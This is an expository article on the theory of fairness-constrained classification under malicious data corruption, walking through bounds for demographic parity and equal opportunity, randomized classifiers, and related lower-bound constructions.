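# Fairness-constrained learning under malicious noise: the results of Blum, Okoroafor, Saha and Stangl

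## The problem: learning under a fairness rule when some of the data are corrupted

Group fairness is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers required to treat different groups of people alike in some measurable respect. A bank might require a loan-approval program to approve the same share of men and women. The program learns from past records, which contain errors because clerks mistype entries, applicants misreport information, and people occasionally tamper with the data on purpose. A fairness rule can make these errors more harmful because it ties decisions about a large group to the statistics of a small one, which a handful of bad records can greatly distort.

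*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how much accuracy a classifier must give up to satisfy a given fairness rule when an adversary controls a small fraction α of the training data. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Princewill Okoroafor of Cornell University and Aadirupa Saha of Apple presented the work at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. The work is purely theoretical, without experiments.

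The answer depends heavily on the rule. In order notation, O(α) means at most a constant times α, Ω(α) means at least a constant times α, and Θ(α) means both. The loss is O(α) for the rules called demographic parity and calibration, and Θ(√α) for equal opportunity. For equalized odds, predictive parity and some other rules, the adversary can force a loss of Ω(1), which does not shrink as α shrinks. If one record in 10,000 is corrupt, α is 0.01% and √α is 1%, a hundred times as much.

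### Classifiers, groups and rules

Each example has a description x (say, an applicant's income and credit history) and a true label y, which is yes or no. It also belongs to either the large group A or the small group B. Examples come independently from a probability distribution D, called the clean distribution, which represents the true population. A classifier h predicts yes or no for each x, and its error is the probability that its prediction is wrong on a fresh example from D.

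The learner chooses a classifier from a given class H. With no fairness rule, the standard method is empirical risk minimization, which picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Under a fairness rule, the learner must minimize error among only those classifiers h in H for which F_A(h) = F_B(h), where F is some statistic of the decisions in each group, A and B. For demographic parity, F is the share of the group that the classifier accepts. For equal opportunity, F is the true positive rate, the share of the group's truly positive members that the classifier accepts.

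The benchmark, h*, is the most accurate classifier in H that satisfies the rule on the clean distribution. The accuracy loss is the learned classifier's error on the clean distribution minus the error of h*. Blum and colleagues assume that H contains at least one fair classifier, so that h* exists. They also assume unlimited data, so any loss comes from the adversary rather than from a limited sample.

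### Malicious noise

The model of corruption goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1985. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, whose result Blum and colleagues set out to get around, describe it as a procedure:

1. A sample of n examples arrives from the clean distribution.
2. Chance marks each example, independently, with probability α, where α is below one half.
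3. The adversary replaces every marked example with anything at all: a new description, a new group, a new label. Unmarked examples stay as they are.
4. The learner receives the n examples, with no sign of which ones the adversary touched.

The adversary knows the distribution, the learning algorithm and the whole sample, and has unlimited computing power. Its only restriction is that it cannot choose which examples to replace. In a stronger model, "nasty noise", it can choose them. Random classification noise is milder, since only the labels change, each flipping with a fixed probability. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes it as benign, in contrast with the adversarial models. Other work on fairness has restricted what the adversary may alter. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, for example, considered an adversary who changes only people's recorded group.

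In an older version of the model, examples arrive one at a time, and the adversary knows only those that have already arrived. Blum and colleagues use this version, restated to simplify the algebra. At each step the adversary picks a corrupted distribution within α of the clean one in total variation distance (no event's probability may differ by more than α between the two), and the learner's next example is drawn from the corrupted distribution. Blum and colleagues note that their guarantees for demographic parity and equal opportunity hold under both versions.

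The reason for assuming such a powerful adversary is mostly that it makes the positive results stronger. A method that works against this adversary also works against every milder kind of corruption at the same rate, including kinds that nobody can describe in advance. The negative results call for more caution, because they prove that some pattern of corruption does the damage on some population but don't show how often real corrupted data follow such a pattern.

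### What corruption costs without a fairness rule

Corrupted data make some error unavoidable even without a fairness requirement. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the classic paper on this problem, Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of rules worth learning, no algorithm can guarantee error below ε unless the corruption rate is below ε/(1+ε). Equivalently, a corruption rate of α leaves an unavoidable error of about α/(1−α). To guarantee 90% accuracy, for example, less than about 9% of the data can be corrupt.

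The proof introduced a technique that they called the method of induced distributions, which is used again below. In their setting, the learner requests positive and negative examples separately. Suppose there are two candidate rules. Rule 1 accepts the point u and rejects the point w, and rule 2 does the opposite. If rule 1 is the true one, let u make up a share ε of the positive examples, and let the adversary return w whenever it gets to answer a request for a positive example. The learner then sees u with probability (1−α)ε and w with probability α. If rule 2 is the true one, let w make up the share ε and let the adversary return u. The two streams of data are identical when α = (1−α)ε, or equivalently α = ε/(1+ε), and the same construction works for the negative examples. The learner then can't tell which rule is true, however much data it sees, and a wrong guess gives it an error of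 ε.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the limit and points out that an adversary with a larger budget can supply honest examples for the surplus. In the other direction, Kearns and Li showed that a classifier with close to the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample has error below ε whenever α is below ε/4. So the error due to corruption without a fairness rule is Θ(α).

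All this assumes a deterministic classifier. In the two-rule example, a randomized classifier that flips a fair coin at u and w errs there only half the time, whichever rule is true. This halves the loss, but randomizing can do no better in both situations at once, so the loss is still of order α. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) treats in general how randomized classifiers beat the best deterministic ones under malicious noise.

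### Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility result

In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Konstantinov and Lampert added fairness to this setting. Their classifiers are deterministic, belong to H, and use a person's description but not the person's group. Their measure of unfairness is the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates on the clean distribution. P0 is the small group's share of the population, and P1 is the large group's.

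Their Theorem 1 covers any α below one half and any P0 up to one half. There is a finite class H such that, whatever the learning algorithm, some population and some adversary produce both of the following with probability at least one half:

- excess error of at least min{α/(1−α), 2P0P1};
- excess demographic-parity gap of at least min{α/(2P0P1(1−α)), 1}.

"Excess" is measured relative to a better classifier in H, which they also call h*, although their theorem does not require it to satisfy parity exactly. Neither bound includes the sample size. The order of choices matters because the population and adversary can be chosen after the algorithm, to exploit its weaknesses.

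The proof builds two populations that the adversary can make look the same. Let η = α/(1−α), and suppose for now that η ≤ 2P0P1. Everyone in either population has one of four descriptions, and H contains two classifiers, h₁ and h₂.

| Description | Share of population | Population 1: group, label | Population 2: group, label | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | P1 − η/2 | A, yes | A, yes | yes | yes |
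| t | P0 − η/2 | B, no | B, no | no | no |
| u | η/2 | B, yes | A, no | yes | no |
| w | η/2 | A, no | B, yes | no | yes |

On population 1, h₁ makes no mistakes, while h₂ gets u and w wrong and so has error η. On population 2, h₂ makes no mistakes and h₁ has error η. The adversary replaces each marked example with u or w, with equal chance, and gives it the group and label it would have in the other population. Each example in the corrupted data is a genuine u with probability (1−α)η/2, which equals α/2, and a false u with probability α/2. The same holds for w. The corrupted data therefore have the same distribution for both populations, so any algorithm must choose the wrong classifier at least half the time on one of them.

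If 1% of the records are corrupted (α = 1%) and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, then η is about 1.01% and 2P0P1 is 9.5%. The excess error is about 1%, and the excess fairness gap is 1.01/9.5, or about 10.6 percentage points, roughly ten times as large.

The example is less natural than those figures suggest, because neither classifier is close to fair. The right one accepts about 99.5% of group A and 10.1% of group B, a gap of 89.4 points, and the wrong one accepts all of A and none of B. The construction is more damaging when the small group is rarer. If group B is 0.5% of the population, η exceeds 2P0P1, and the adversary needs only part of the budget. The right classifier then accepts 99.5% of both groups. The wrong one still accepts everyone in A and nobody in B, but its error is only about one percentage point higher than the right one's.

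Theorem 3, a companion result, shows that the gap can be too large even without that percentage point of extra error. For some populations, the adversary can make any algorithm return, with probability at least one half, a classifier that has the lowest error in H but a gap that is too large by at least min{α/(2P0), 1}. With the numbers of the first example, this is 10 points. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this perhaps the more worrying case, because checking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

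They prove the same pair of results for equal opportunity. These bounds depend on P10, the share of the population who are truly positive members of the disadvantaged group, and P11, the corresponding share for the other group. In Theorem 2, the excess error is at least min{α/(1−α), 2P10, 2(1−P10−P11)}, and the excess gap in true positive rates is at least min{α/(2(1−α)P10), 1, (1−P10−P11)/P10}. If half of each group is positive and group B is again 5% of the population, P10 is 2.5% and the excess gap doubles to about 20 points. In Theorem 4, the version with optimal accuracy, the bound on the gap is min{α/(2(1−α)P10), 1} multiplied by 1 − P10/P11, a factor they believe is an artifact of the proof.

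These bounds have the right order. When H contains a classifier that is best in both accuracy and fairness, Konstantinov and Lampert give an algorithm that, with enough data, keeps the excess error to about 6α and the excess gap to O(α/P0) for demographic parity, or O(α/P10) for equal opportunity. The main damage is therefore to fairness, and it grows as the small group gets rarer.

They point out a loophole. If H contains a classifier that accepts everybody, a learner can always return it and be perfectly fair against any adversary, though the classifier will be useless. To prove their theorems, they therefore have to construct a class that contains no such classifier.

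### A larger class and a different test

Blum and colleagues enlarge the class H by adding randomized versions of its classifiers. For each h in H and any numbers p and q between 0 and 1, they define a classifier that follows h with probability 1−p and otherwise answers yes with probability q, regardless of the person's description. The set of all these classifiers is the randomized expansion of H, written PQ(H). The learner here is improper, meaning that it may choose a classifier outside H, whereas a proper learner must choose one from H.

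Setting p = 0 gives the original classifiers. Setting p = 1 and q = 1 gives the classifier that accepts everybody, so PQ(H) always contains the loophole. The useful members lie between these extremes. If h accepts a share F of some group, the randomized version accepts (1−p)F + pq, and the learner can adjust that share up or down by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, when h accepts half of a group, p = 2% and q = 0 bring the rate down to 49%. The drawback is that the classifier departs from h on some people chosen at random, without regard to merit.

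To succeed, the learner must find a classifier that satisfies the fairness rule exactly on the corrupted distribution, the only one the learner can observe, and whose error on the clean distribution is within some β(α) of the error of h*. The task for each fairness rule is to find the smallest β that a learner can guarantee.

This setting differs from Konstantinov and Lampert's in three ways. Classifiers can be randomized. They can also be group-aware, so the learner can use one member of PQ(H) for group A and another for group B. Finally, the fairness rule applies to the corrupted data, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert measured unfairness on the clean population.

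Letting a classifier use group membership can make the problem much easier. In both populations in the table above, every disputed person is labeled yes in group B and no in group A. A classifier that could use the group freely would therefore make no mistakes, but one that could only pick h₁ or h₂ for each group would still have to guess.

The change of test matters even more, because a classifier can pass the new test and still have a fairness gap on the clean population, which is the one its decisions affect. The harm in Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 3, hidden unfairness at full accuracy, would not appear as an accuracy loss. So a small β means that a fairness rule need not ruin accuracy when the data are corrupt. It does not mean that the resulting decisions are fair, and it does not contradict the earlier theorems.

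The two papers also differ more than the later one suggests. Blum and colleagues summarize the earlier result as an Ω(1) loss of accuracy for proper learners, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but the theorems as stated do not show this. The bound on excess error never exceeds α/(1−α), which an adversary can inflict without a fairness rule, and it goes to zero as α does. The unfairness, however, can be large relative to α. The summary may stem from a remark by Konstantinov and Lampert that the adversary can push the learner "a constant away from optimality" in both accuracy and fairness, where "constant" most naturally means a quantity that more data will not reduce.

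A short argument from Blum and colleagues' own test does, however, give an Ω(1) loss for proper learners. Let half of each group be truly positive, and let H consist of a perfect classifier and one that accepts everybody. The adversary turns the marked examples into members of group B whom the perfect classifier accepts. The perfect classifier now appears to accept slightly more than 50% of group B but still 50% of group A, so it breaks demographic parity on the corrupted data. Using a different classifier for each group does not help, because the rates still differ. The proper learner therefore has to accept everybody, with an error of 50%, however small α is. A learner with PQ(H) can keep the perfect classifier and reject a few members of group B at random, just enough to bring the apparent rate back to 50%.

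## Demographic parity: a loss proportional to the corruption

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group, regardless of true labels. Blum and colleagues point out that a classifier that tosses a coin for every applicant satisfies this rule, although it is useless as a predictor. An adversary can make a fair classifier look unfair just by changing the apparent make-up of a group.

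In this section's running example, α is 1%, group B is 5% of the population, and the benchmark classifier h* accepts 30% of each group, so it is exactly fair on the clean distribution.

### How far the adversary can shift an acceptance rate

Take a group that makes up a share r of the population, and let F be the share of the group that h accepts. In the corrupted data, genuine members of the group make up (1−α)r of all records. Suppose the adversary adds false members amounting to a share a of all records, and h accepts false members amounting to a share e. The group's apparent acceptance rate is then

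F̃ = ((1−α)rF + e) / ((1−α)r + a),

and subtracting F gives

F̃ − F = (e − aF) / ((1−α)r + a).

Since e lies between 0 and a, the numerator is never larger than a in size. The fraction a/((1−α)r + a) grows with a, and a cannot exceed α. Therefore

|F̃ − F| ≤ α / ((1−α)r + α).

This is Proposition 3 of Blum and colleagues. For group B in the example, the bound is 0.01/0.0595, or 16.8 percentage points. For group A, which is 95% of the population, it is about 1.1 points.

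The adversary's best attack is to turn every marked record into a member of B whom h* accepts. B's apparent acceptance rate becomes (0.01485 + 0.01)/0.0595, or 41.8%, while A's stays at 30%. The marked records now make up 16.8% of B, but the rate rises only 11.8 points because h* already accepted 30% of B.

This derivation assumes that the records to be replaced are chosen at random. The restatement in terms of total variation distance gives the adversary slightly more power, because it could also choose which genuine records to remove. By swapping rejected members of B for accepted ones, the adversary could shift B's rate by α/r, or 20 points. The results below are of the same order either way.

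### Making the benchmark look fair again

After the attack, h* breaks the rule on the only data the learner can see. Theorem 4 of Blum and colleagues states that some classifier in the randomized expansion PQ(H) nevertheless satisfies the rule on the corrupted data and has an error within O(α) of that of h*. The proof builds this classifier by bringing each group's apparent rate back to its true value:

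- If the apparent rate F̃ is too high, set q = 0 and p = (F̃ − F)/F̃. The classifier rejects a member of the group outright with probability p and otherwise follows h*.
- If F̃ is too low, set q = 1 and p = (F − F̃)/(1 − F̃). The classifier accepts outright with probability p and otherwise follows h*.

In both cases the new apparent rate, (1−p)F̃ + pq, equals F. Since h* was fair on the clean distribution, F is the same for both groups, and the repaired classifier passes the test. In the example, group A needs no repair. For group B, p is (0.418 − 0.30)/0.418, or about 0.28, so the classifier rejects about 28% of B's members regardless of their applications.

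When the apparent rate is too high, a decision changes only if h* would have accepted the person and the coin flip results in a rejection. On the clean distribution, this happens to a share p × F × r of the population. Blum and colleagues use F̃ in place of F and state the share as exactly (F̃ − F) × r, but this is only an upper bound because F̃ is larger than F. In the opposite case, the exact share is p(1−F)r, and their formula is again an upper bound because 1−F is smaller than 1−F̃. The slip is harmless, since the proof only needs an upper bound. In the example, the exact share is 0.28 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.42% of all decisions, while the printed formula gives 0.59%.

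Combining this with Proposition 3, the share of decisions changed in a group of size r is at most

r × α / ((1−α)r + α) ≤ α/(1−α).

The group's size cancels because the adversary can distort a group's rate roughly in proportion to 1/r, but correcting the distortion affects only a share r of the population. Across two groups, the share of decisions changed is therefore at most 2α/(1−α), or 2.02% when α is 1%. This bound is loose because it lets the adversary use its whole budget on each group. When the groups share one budget, the total is at most α/(1−α), however many groups there are. Each changed decision adds at most one mistake, so the same bounds apply to the extra error.

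The number of decisions the repair changes depends on which group it adjusts. The learner could also restore parity by raising A's acceptance rate to 41.8%, but it would then have to accept about 17% of the people in A whom h* rejects, which would change 11.2% of all decisions.

### From a good classifier to a learner that finds it

The printed proof shows only that a suitable classifier exists. The learner cannot build it by the construction above, because it knows neither h* nor the true acceptance rates. But it can search PQ(H) for the classifier with the lowest error on the corrupted data among those that satisfy demographic parity on that data. The repaired classifier is one of the candidates, so on the corrupted data the learner's choice has no more error than the repaired classifier. Any classifier's error differs by at most α between the clean and corrupted distributions. Converting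 both classifiers' errors to the clean distribution therefore adds at most 2α, and the total loss is at most 2α/(1−α) + 2α, about 4α. This is still O(α), the same order of loss that corruption causes without any fairness rule.

A proper learner does far worse if H contains only h* and a classifier that rejects everyone. As in the earlier example with a classifier that accepts everyone, any difference between the apparent rates rules out h*, however small α is. The learner then has to reject everyone, so if h* is perfect, the learner's error rises from zero to 30%. With PQ(H), the loss is 0.42%.

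This contrast depends on the demand for exact equality. A proper learner allowed a gap of 12 points could keep h*.

### What randomization gains in other settings

Randomization can reduce error even when the data are clean. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group has the same description, and three quarters of them are positive. Half of the second group also have this description, and half of those are positive. The other half share a different description, and none of them are positive.

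A deterministic classifier must accept all of the first group or none of it, so under demographic parity it must accept everybody or nobody. Its error is 1/2 in both cases. A randomized classifier can accept a random half of the first group and exactly those in the second group who have the first description. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate, and the error is 3/8.

Agarwal and Deshpande also describe the most accurate classifier under demographic parity in general, assuming full knowledge of the distribution. It ranks the members of each group by their probability of being positive and accepts the same top fraction of both groups. It decides at random only when the cutoff falls among people with equal probabilities, so randomness affects at most one such set per group.

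The benchmark h* in Theorem 4 comes from the original class, before randomization. If H contains all deterministic classifiers that may use group membership, then h* has error 1/2 in their example, while PQ(H) contains the classifier with error 3/8. A learner using PQ(H) can thus beat the benchmark even when no data is corrupted. The theorem as printed bounds the difference between the learner's error and that of h* in both directions, but for such a learner, only the bound on how much worse it does than h* can hold.

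Randomization also helps when there is no fairness rule, though by much less. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Guy Blanc shows that randomization can halve the error in general, as it does in the two-rule example, so the best achievable error under malicious noise is ½·α/(1−α). With 10% of the data corrupt, that is 5.6%, compared with 11.1% for a deterministic learner. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved in 1999 that no learner could reduce the error below half the deterministic limit, but with a realistic amount of data their own method only reduced it to 6/7 of that limit.

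Blanc's learner looks for a randomized classifier that would do well on every large part of the data that some classifier in the class fits perfectly. The honest records form one such part, so the learner doesn't have to identify the false ones. The classifier it returns chooses at random among majority votes, each taken over at most seven members of the class.

Choosing at random among the classifiers in H is not enough. Suppose there are ten descriptions and H consists of ten classifiers, each of which accepts exactly one description. Suppose also that no honest person has the description that the true classifier accepts. With 10% corruption, the adversary can supply that description so that the data show all ten equally often, always labeled no. Blanc shows that every mixture of the ten classifiers then has an expected error of at least 10% for some choice of the true classifier. Rejecting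 everybody would make no errors, but no mixture of the ten does that. PQ(H) includes the classifier that rejects everybody, so it contains more than mixtures of classifiers in H.

Blanc also connects robustness with two other fairness conditions, multiaccuracy and calibration. A predictor that gives each person a score is multiaccurate if its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every classifier in a chosen class. If the class includes indicators for certain groups, the average score in each group must be close to the group's actual share of positives. A predictor is calibrated if the share of positives among people with the same score matches that score, so that 70% of the people it scores at 70% are positive.

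When the adversary can only corrupt labels and must fix its scheme in advance, multiaccuracy is equivalent to learning with optimal error. A predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated can be converted into an optimal learner for malicious noise, though this takes more data than the direct method. These conditions compare predictions with labels, which may be why they help to recover the truth. Demographic parity ignores labels, and Theorem 4 guarantees only that enforcing it does little harm to accuracy.

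### The unfairness that remains

The repaired classifier is fair only on the corrupted data. On the uncorrupted data, h* accepts 30% of group B, and the repaired classifier rejects 28% of those people. It therefore accepts about 21.5% of B, against 30% of A. The ratio is 72%, below the 80% that US employment guidelines use as a rough threshold for adverse impact (the four-fifths rule).

If h* makes no mistakes and the adversary labels the false records yes, a learner that minimizes error on the corrupted data under the rule would actually return the repaired classifier. Without the rule, the learner could return h*, which fits every record, including the false ones, and is fair to the real population. Enforcing parity on the corrupted data here makes the classifier both less accurate and less fair.

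The adversary added records that made B look more successful, yet this led the rule to accept fewer of B's real members. If the adversary had added rejected members instead, B's apparent rate would have fallen to 25%, and the repair would have raised its true rate to 34.7%.

The next table shows the first attack for groups of different sizes, with α still 1% and a true rate of 30% in both groups.

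| B's share of population | Apparent rate of h* in B | Chance of outright rejection | B's true acceptance rate after repair | Share of all decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.4% | 0.10 | 27.0% | 0.61% |
| 5% | 41.8% | 0.28 | 21.5% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 65.2% | 0.54 | 13.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 93.7% | 0.68 | 9.6% | 0.02% |

As the group gets smaller, the accuracy loss shrinks but its members are treated worse. In the last row, the repair rejects two thirds of the people in B whom h* would have accepted, yet this is where someone monitoring only overall accuracy would notice the least. Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems describe this kind of hidden unfairness.

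In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove a limit that applies to every learner in their related model, where the adversary changes people's recorded groups. Let η be the corruption rate and λ a lower bound on the probability of the relevant groups and events. In the worst case, any algorithm that keeps its fairness violation below η/(20λ) has an accuracy of at most 95%. If the groups can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can guarantee anything useful about accuracy and fairness together. *FLEA* (2021) studies a setting where the learner has more information, because the training data come from several sources. It warns that bad data can lead fair learners to produce unfair classifiers without detecting it.

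### Should decisions depend on chance?

Many people would object to the repair even if the final acceptance rates were equal, because it treats similar people differently. Two members of B with identical applications can get different answers, and so can one person who applies twice. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) raise this objection in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* and add that people can exploit randomized classifiers by trying repeatedly. In the example, an applicant whom h* would accept has a 72% chance of acceptance on the first try and a 92% chance of at least one acceptance in two tries, if each try uses a new coin flip. If everyone in B reapplied, that would undo most of the repair.

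One reply is that fairness between individuals should concern their chances of acceptance. Wu and colleagues define a classifier as fair if the difference between two people's chances is at most a constant times the distance between their descriptions, plus a small allowance. Deterministic classifiers do badly by this standard because they always accept someone just above the cutoff and always reject someone just below it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which deals with people who adjust their applications to suit the classifier, shows that drawing the cutoff at random can satisfy a condition of this type in cases where no deterministic classifier can.

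This argument gives PQ(H) little support. Within group B, the repair reduces the jump at the cutoff from 100 percentage points to 72, which is still large. Two members of B with the same application still have the same chance of acceptance, but the repair creates a new inequality between the groups. If two people have the same application and h* would accept both, the one in A is certain to be accepted and the one in B has a 72% chance.

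Another reply is to flip the coins in advance, by computing a fixed pseudo-random number from each application so that the same application always gets the same answer. Wu and colleagues show that the standard way of doing this keeps overall acceptance rates close to their targets but can give nearly identical people different answers about half the time. Comparing everyone's chance of acceptance with a single random threshold preserves fairness between individuals but makes overall rates less reliable. In the example, the threshold would leave h* unchanged with probability 0.72 and otherwise reject everyone in B, so parity would fail on the corrupted data in either case. Wu and colleagues' compromise uses hash functions that tend to give similar people the same number.

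Blanc notes that randomness is easy to remove, with little change in error, when no single description is common. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) proves a version of this for several standard distributions, including the Gaussian. Under a fairness rule, however, the adversary can make a description common by giving all the false records the same one. These records would be about 17% of the apparent members of B, and a deterministic classifier would have to accept or reject all of them. Replacing the example's coin flips with fixed decisions would then give B an apparent acceptance rate of about 35% or 18%, and the learner would have to change other decisions to get back to 30%. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) accepts that some applications need deterministic answers, even if that means lower accuracy or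 a mild breach of the fairness rule.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires chance. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that when several people have a claim to something only one can have, a lottery gives each claim some weight. People with stronger claims should have better chances, but everyone with a claim should have some chance. Jain and colleagues add that predictions of who deserves what are uncertain, and that when many employers use the same deterministic software, they may all reject the same people.

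These are good reasons for some lotteries, but the repair is a different kind of lottery. It gives everyone in B whom h* accepts the same chance, however strong their claims, and gives those h* rejects no chance. Members of A face no lottery. The repair turns people in B away because false records inflated their group's apparent success, not because places are scarce or there is any doubt about the applicants.

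Public opinion is also against lotteries. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults about cases in which two equally good models disagree about a person, in tasks ranging from tumor detection to airline upgrades. When comparing pairs of methods for resolving the disagreement, respondents most often preferred to let a human expert decide and least often preferred to choose at random. A lottery is easier to justify when the models are equally good, so people would probably like the repair even less.

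## Equal opportunity: a loss proportional to the square root of the corruption

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so a loan program must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from group A as from group B. It does not limit how many uncreditworthy applicants the program approves. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity depends on the labels, and the adversary chooses the labels of the false records.

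In this section's running example, α is 1%, group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%. Half of each group is truly positive, and the benchmark classifier h* makes no mistakes, so its true positive rate is 100% in both groups.

### How far the adversary can shift a true positive rate

Let r⁺ be the share of the population that belongs to a given group and is truly positive. Proposition 5 of Blum and colleagues bounds the change in the group's apparent true positive rate, for any fixed classifier, by

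α / ((1−α)r⁺ + α).

This is the bound for demographic parity with r⁺ in place of the group's whole share r, and the derivation is the same. The adversary only has to outweigh the group's positives, since the group's other members don't affect its true positive rate.

For B in the example, r⁺ is 5% and the bound is 0.01/0.0595, or 16.8 percentage points. For A, the bound is 2.2 points. The adversary can reach the bound for B exactly by replacing every marked record with one of a member of B who is labeled positive but looks like the people h* rejects. In the loan example, these would be records of applicants with terrible credit histories who are listed as having repaid in full. Genuine positives then make up 83.2% of B's apparent positives, and h* accepts none of the others, so its apparent rate in B falls from 100% to 83.2%.

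### Why the repair costs more

Under demographic parity, when the apparent acceptance rate F̃ was below the true rate F, the repair accepted each person outright with probability (F − F̃)/(1 − F̃). This added little loss because it changed decisions only for the people h* rejected, who were about 1 − F̃ of the group. Multiplying that share by the probability cancels the denominator, so the repair changed decisions for about F − F̃ of the group.

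Under equal opportunity, F̃ is a rate among positives, so 1 − F̃ is the share of apparent positives that h* rejects. This share is 16.8% in the example, although h* rejects half of B's real members. The learner can't reserve the random acceptances for real positives, because the examples falsely labelled positive have the same descriptions as real negatives. To bring B's rate back to 100%, the formula gives a probability of (1 − 0.832)/(1 − 0.832) = 1, so the learner must accept everyone in B. This misclassifies all of B's negatives and adds 5 percentage points of error.

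The learner can instead leave B alone and lower A's rate to 83.2% by rejecting 16.8% of the people in A whom h* accepts. The people in A whom h* accepts make up 45% of the population, so accuracy falls by 7.6 percentage points.

If B's share is r and α is much smaller than r, the loss from accepting all of B is r/2, and the loss from lowering A's rate is roughly α/r. The first grows with r while the second shrinks, so the adversary does the most damage when the two are about equal. This happens when r is around √(2α), and the loss is then about √(α/2).

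Blum and colleagues explain the difficulty differently in their main text. They imagine that the adversary pushes a classifier's true positive rate in some group from 95% up to 100%. They compare getting it back to 95% to finding a needle in a haystack, and suggest that raising the other groups to 100% might be easier. With randomized classifiers, however, lowering the rate is easier. Rejecting a random 5% of the people the classifier accepts in that group brings the rate back to 95% with little added error, whereas raising another group's rate to exactly 100% by random acceptances means accepting everyone in it. The proof in their appendix uses the harder direction, raising a rate to 100%, with a benchmark whose true positive rate is 100%.

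### The upper bound

Under equal opportunity, a learner using the randomized expansion PQ(H) loses at most O(√α) (Theorem 6). The proof again modifies h* until it passes the fairness test, but this time it changes one group's apparent rate to match the other's instead of restoring the true rates. The sizes of the groups determine which one it changes.

**One group is small.** Suppose B's share is at most √α/(1−√α), which is 11.1% when α is 1%. The learner follows h* in A and adjusts B until its apparent rate equals A's. Even if this changes every decision in B, it affects at most about √α of the population. (The printed proof names the wrong one of its two classifiers here, the one that adjusts A, but the argument works once the labels are swapped.)

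**Both groups are larger than that.** The learner now has to pick the direction in which adjustment is cheap:

- If the higher of the two apparent rates is above one half, the learner lowers it to the other. The probability of an outright rejection is the gap between the rates divided by the higher rate, which is less than twice the gap.
- Otherwise, both rates are at most one half, and the learner raises the lower one. The probability of an outright acceptance is the gap divided by one minus the lower rate, again at most twice the gap.

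The two true rates were equal, so the gap is at most the sum of the two shifts that Proposition 5 allows. Suppose at least a 1/c fraction of each group is positive. Then r⁺ is at least r/c, and since r is above √α/(1−√α), each shift is at most c√α. The learner therefore changes at most a 4c√α fraction of all decisions, which is O(√α) for a fixed c.

If B were 30% of the population in the example, the attack would lower its apparent rate by only 6.3 points. Lowering A's rate by the same amount would reduce accuracy by about 2.2 points, while accepting all of B would reduce it by 15.

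As under demographic parity, the learner doesn't know h* and has to search PQ(H) instead, which adds at most 2α to the loss.

### The lower bound

Theorem 7 states that no learner can do better than order √α on every population, even if it may return a classifier of any kind. The proof uses a population with only four descriptions, in which B's share is √α. With α at 1%, this is the running example:

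| Description | Group | True label | Share of clean distribution | Share of corrupted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | yes | 45% | 44.55% |
| x₂ | A | no | 45% | 44.55% |
| x₃ | B | yes | 5% | 4.95% |
| x₄ | B | no | 5% | 4.95% labeled no, 1% labeled yes |

Any classifier, randomized or not, amounts to four numbers here: the probabilities p₁ to p₄ with which it accepts each description. Let α′ be the false share of B's apparent positives, 16.8%. On the corrupted data, the true positive rate is p₁ in A and (1−α′)p₃ + α′p₄ in B. Setting these equal gives

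1 − p₁ = (1−α′)(1−p₃) + α′(1−p₄) ≥ α′(1−p₄).

So unless the classifier always accepts x₄, it must reject some of A's positives. Its error on the clean distribution is

0.45(1 − p₁ + p₂) + 0.05(1 − p₃ + p₄).

The learner does best by answering correctly every time on x₂ and x₃, so p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1. The error is then 0.0756(1−p₄) + 0.05p₄, a weighted average of 7.56% and 5%, which reaches its minimum of 5% at p₄ = 1. The learner's best classifier therefore accepts everyone in B and makes no mistakes in A. Since h* has zero error, the classifier's 5% error is also its accuracy loss.

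For general α, the same steps give a loss of at least √α/2. The last inequality in the printed proof requires α to be below about 7.2%, which is acceptable because the result concerns small α. If the corruption is cut a hundredfold, to 0.01%, B shrinks to 1% of the population in this construction, and the loss falls only tenfold, to 0.5%.

This proof differs from those of Kearns and Li and of Konstantinov and Lampert, where the learner loses because it can't distinguish two possible populations. Here, a learner told exactly which records were false would still lose 5%, because it has to pass the fairness test on the corrupted data. If the test allowed a gap of 17 points, the learner could return h*.

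The test is still worth taking seriously because the same data could have come, without corruption, from a population in which some people at x₄ really are positive, and h* would be unfair to them. Ignoring the gap would mean assuming that the data were corrupt.

The effect on B also differs from that of the demographic parity repair, which left B with a lower acceptance rate than A on the clean population. The classifier that accepts all of B has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups on the clean population too, so it satisfies equal opportunity there. But it approves every bad applicant in B and none in A. A lender would lose money on those loans, and many of the borrowers would be worse off for taking them.

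### When one group has few positives

The bound of 4c√α assumes that positives make up at least 1/c of each group. In the conference version of the paper, Blum and colleagues state Theorem 6 without this assumption, for any class and any distribution. They added the assumption in an August 2024 revision and suggested thinking of c as at most 20, which means at least 5% positives in each group.

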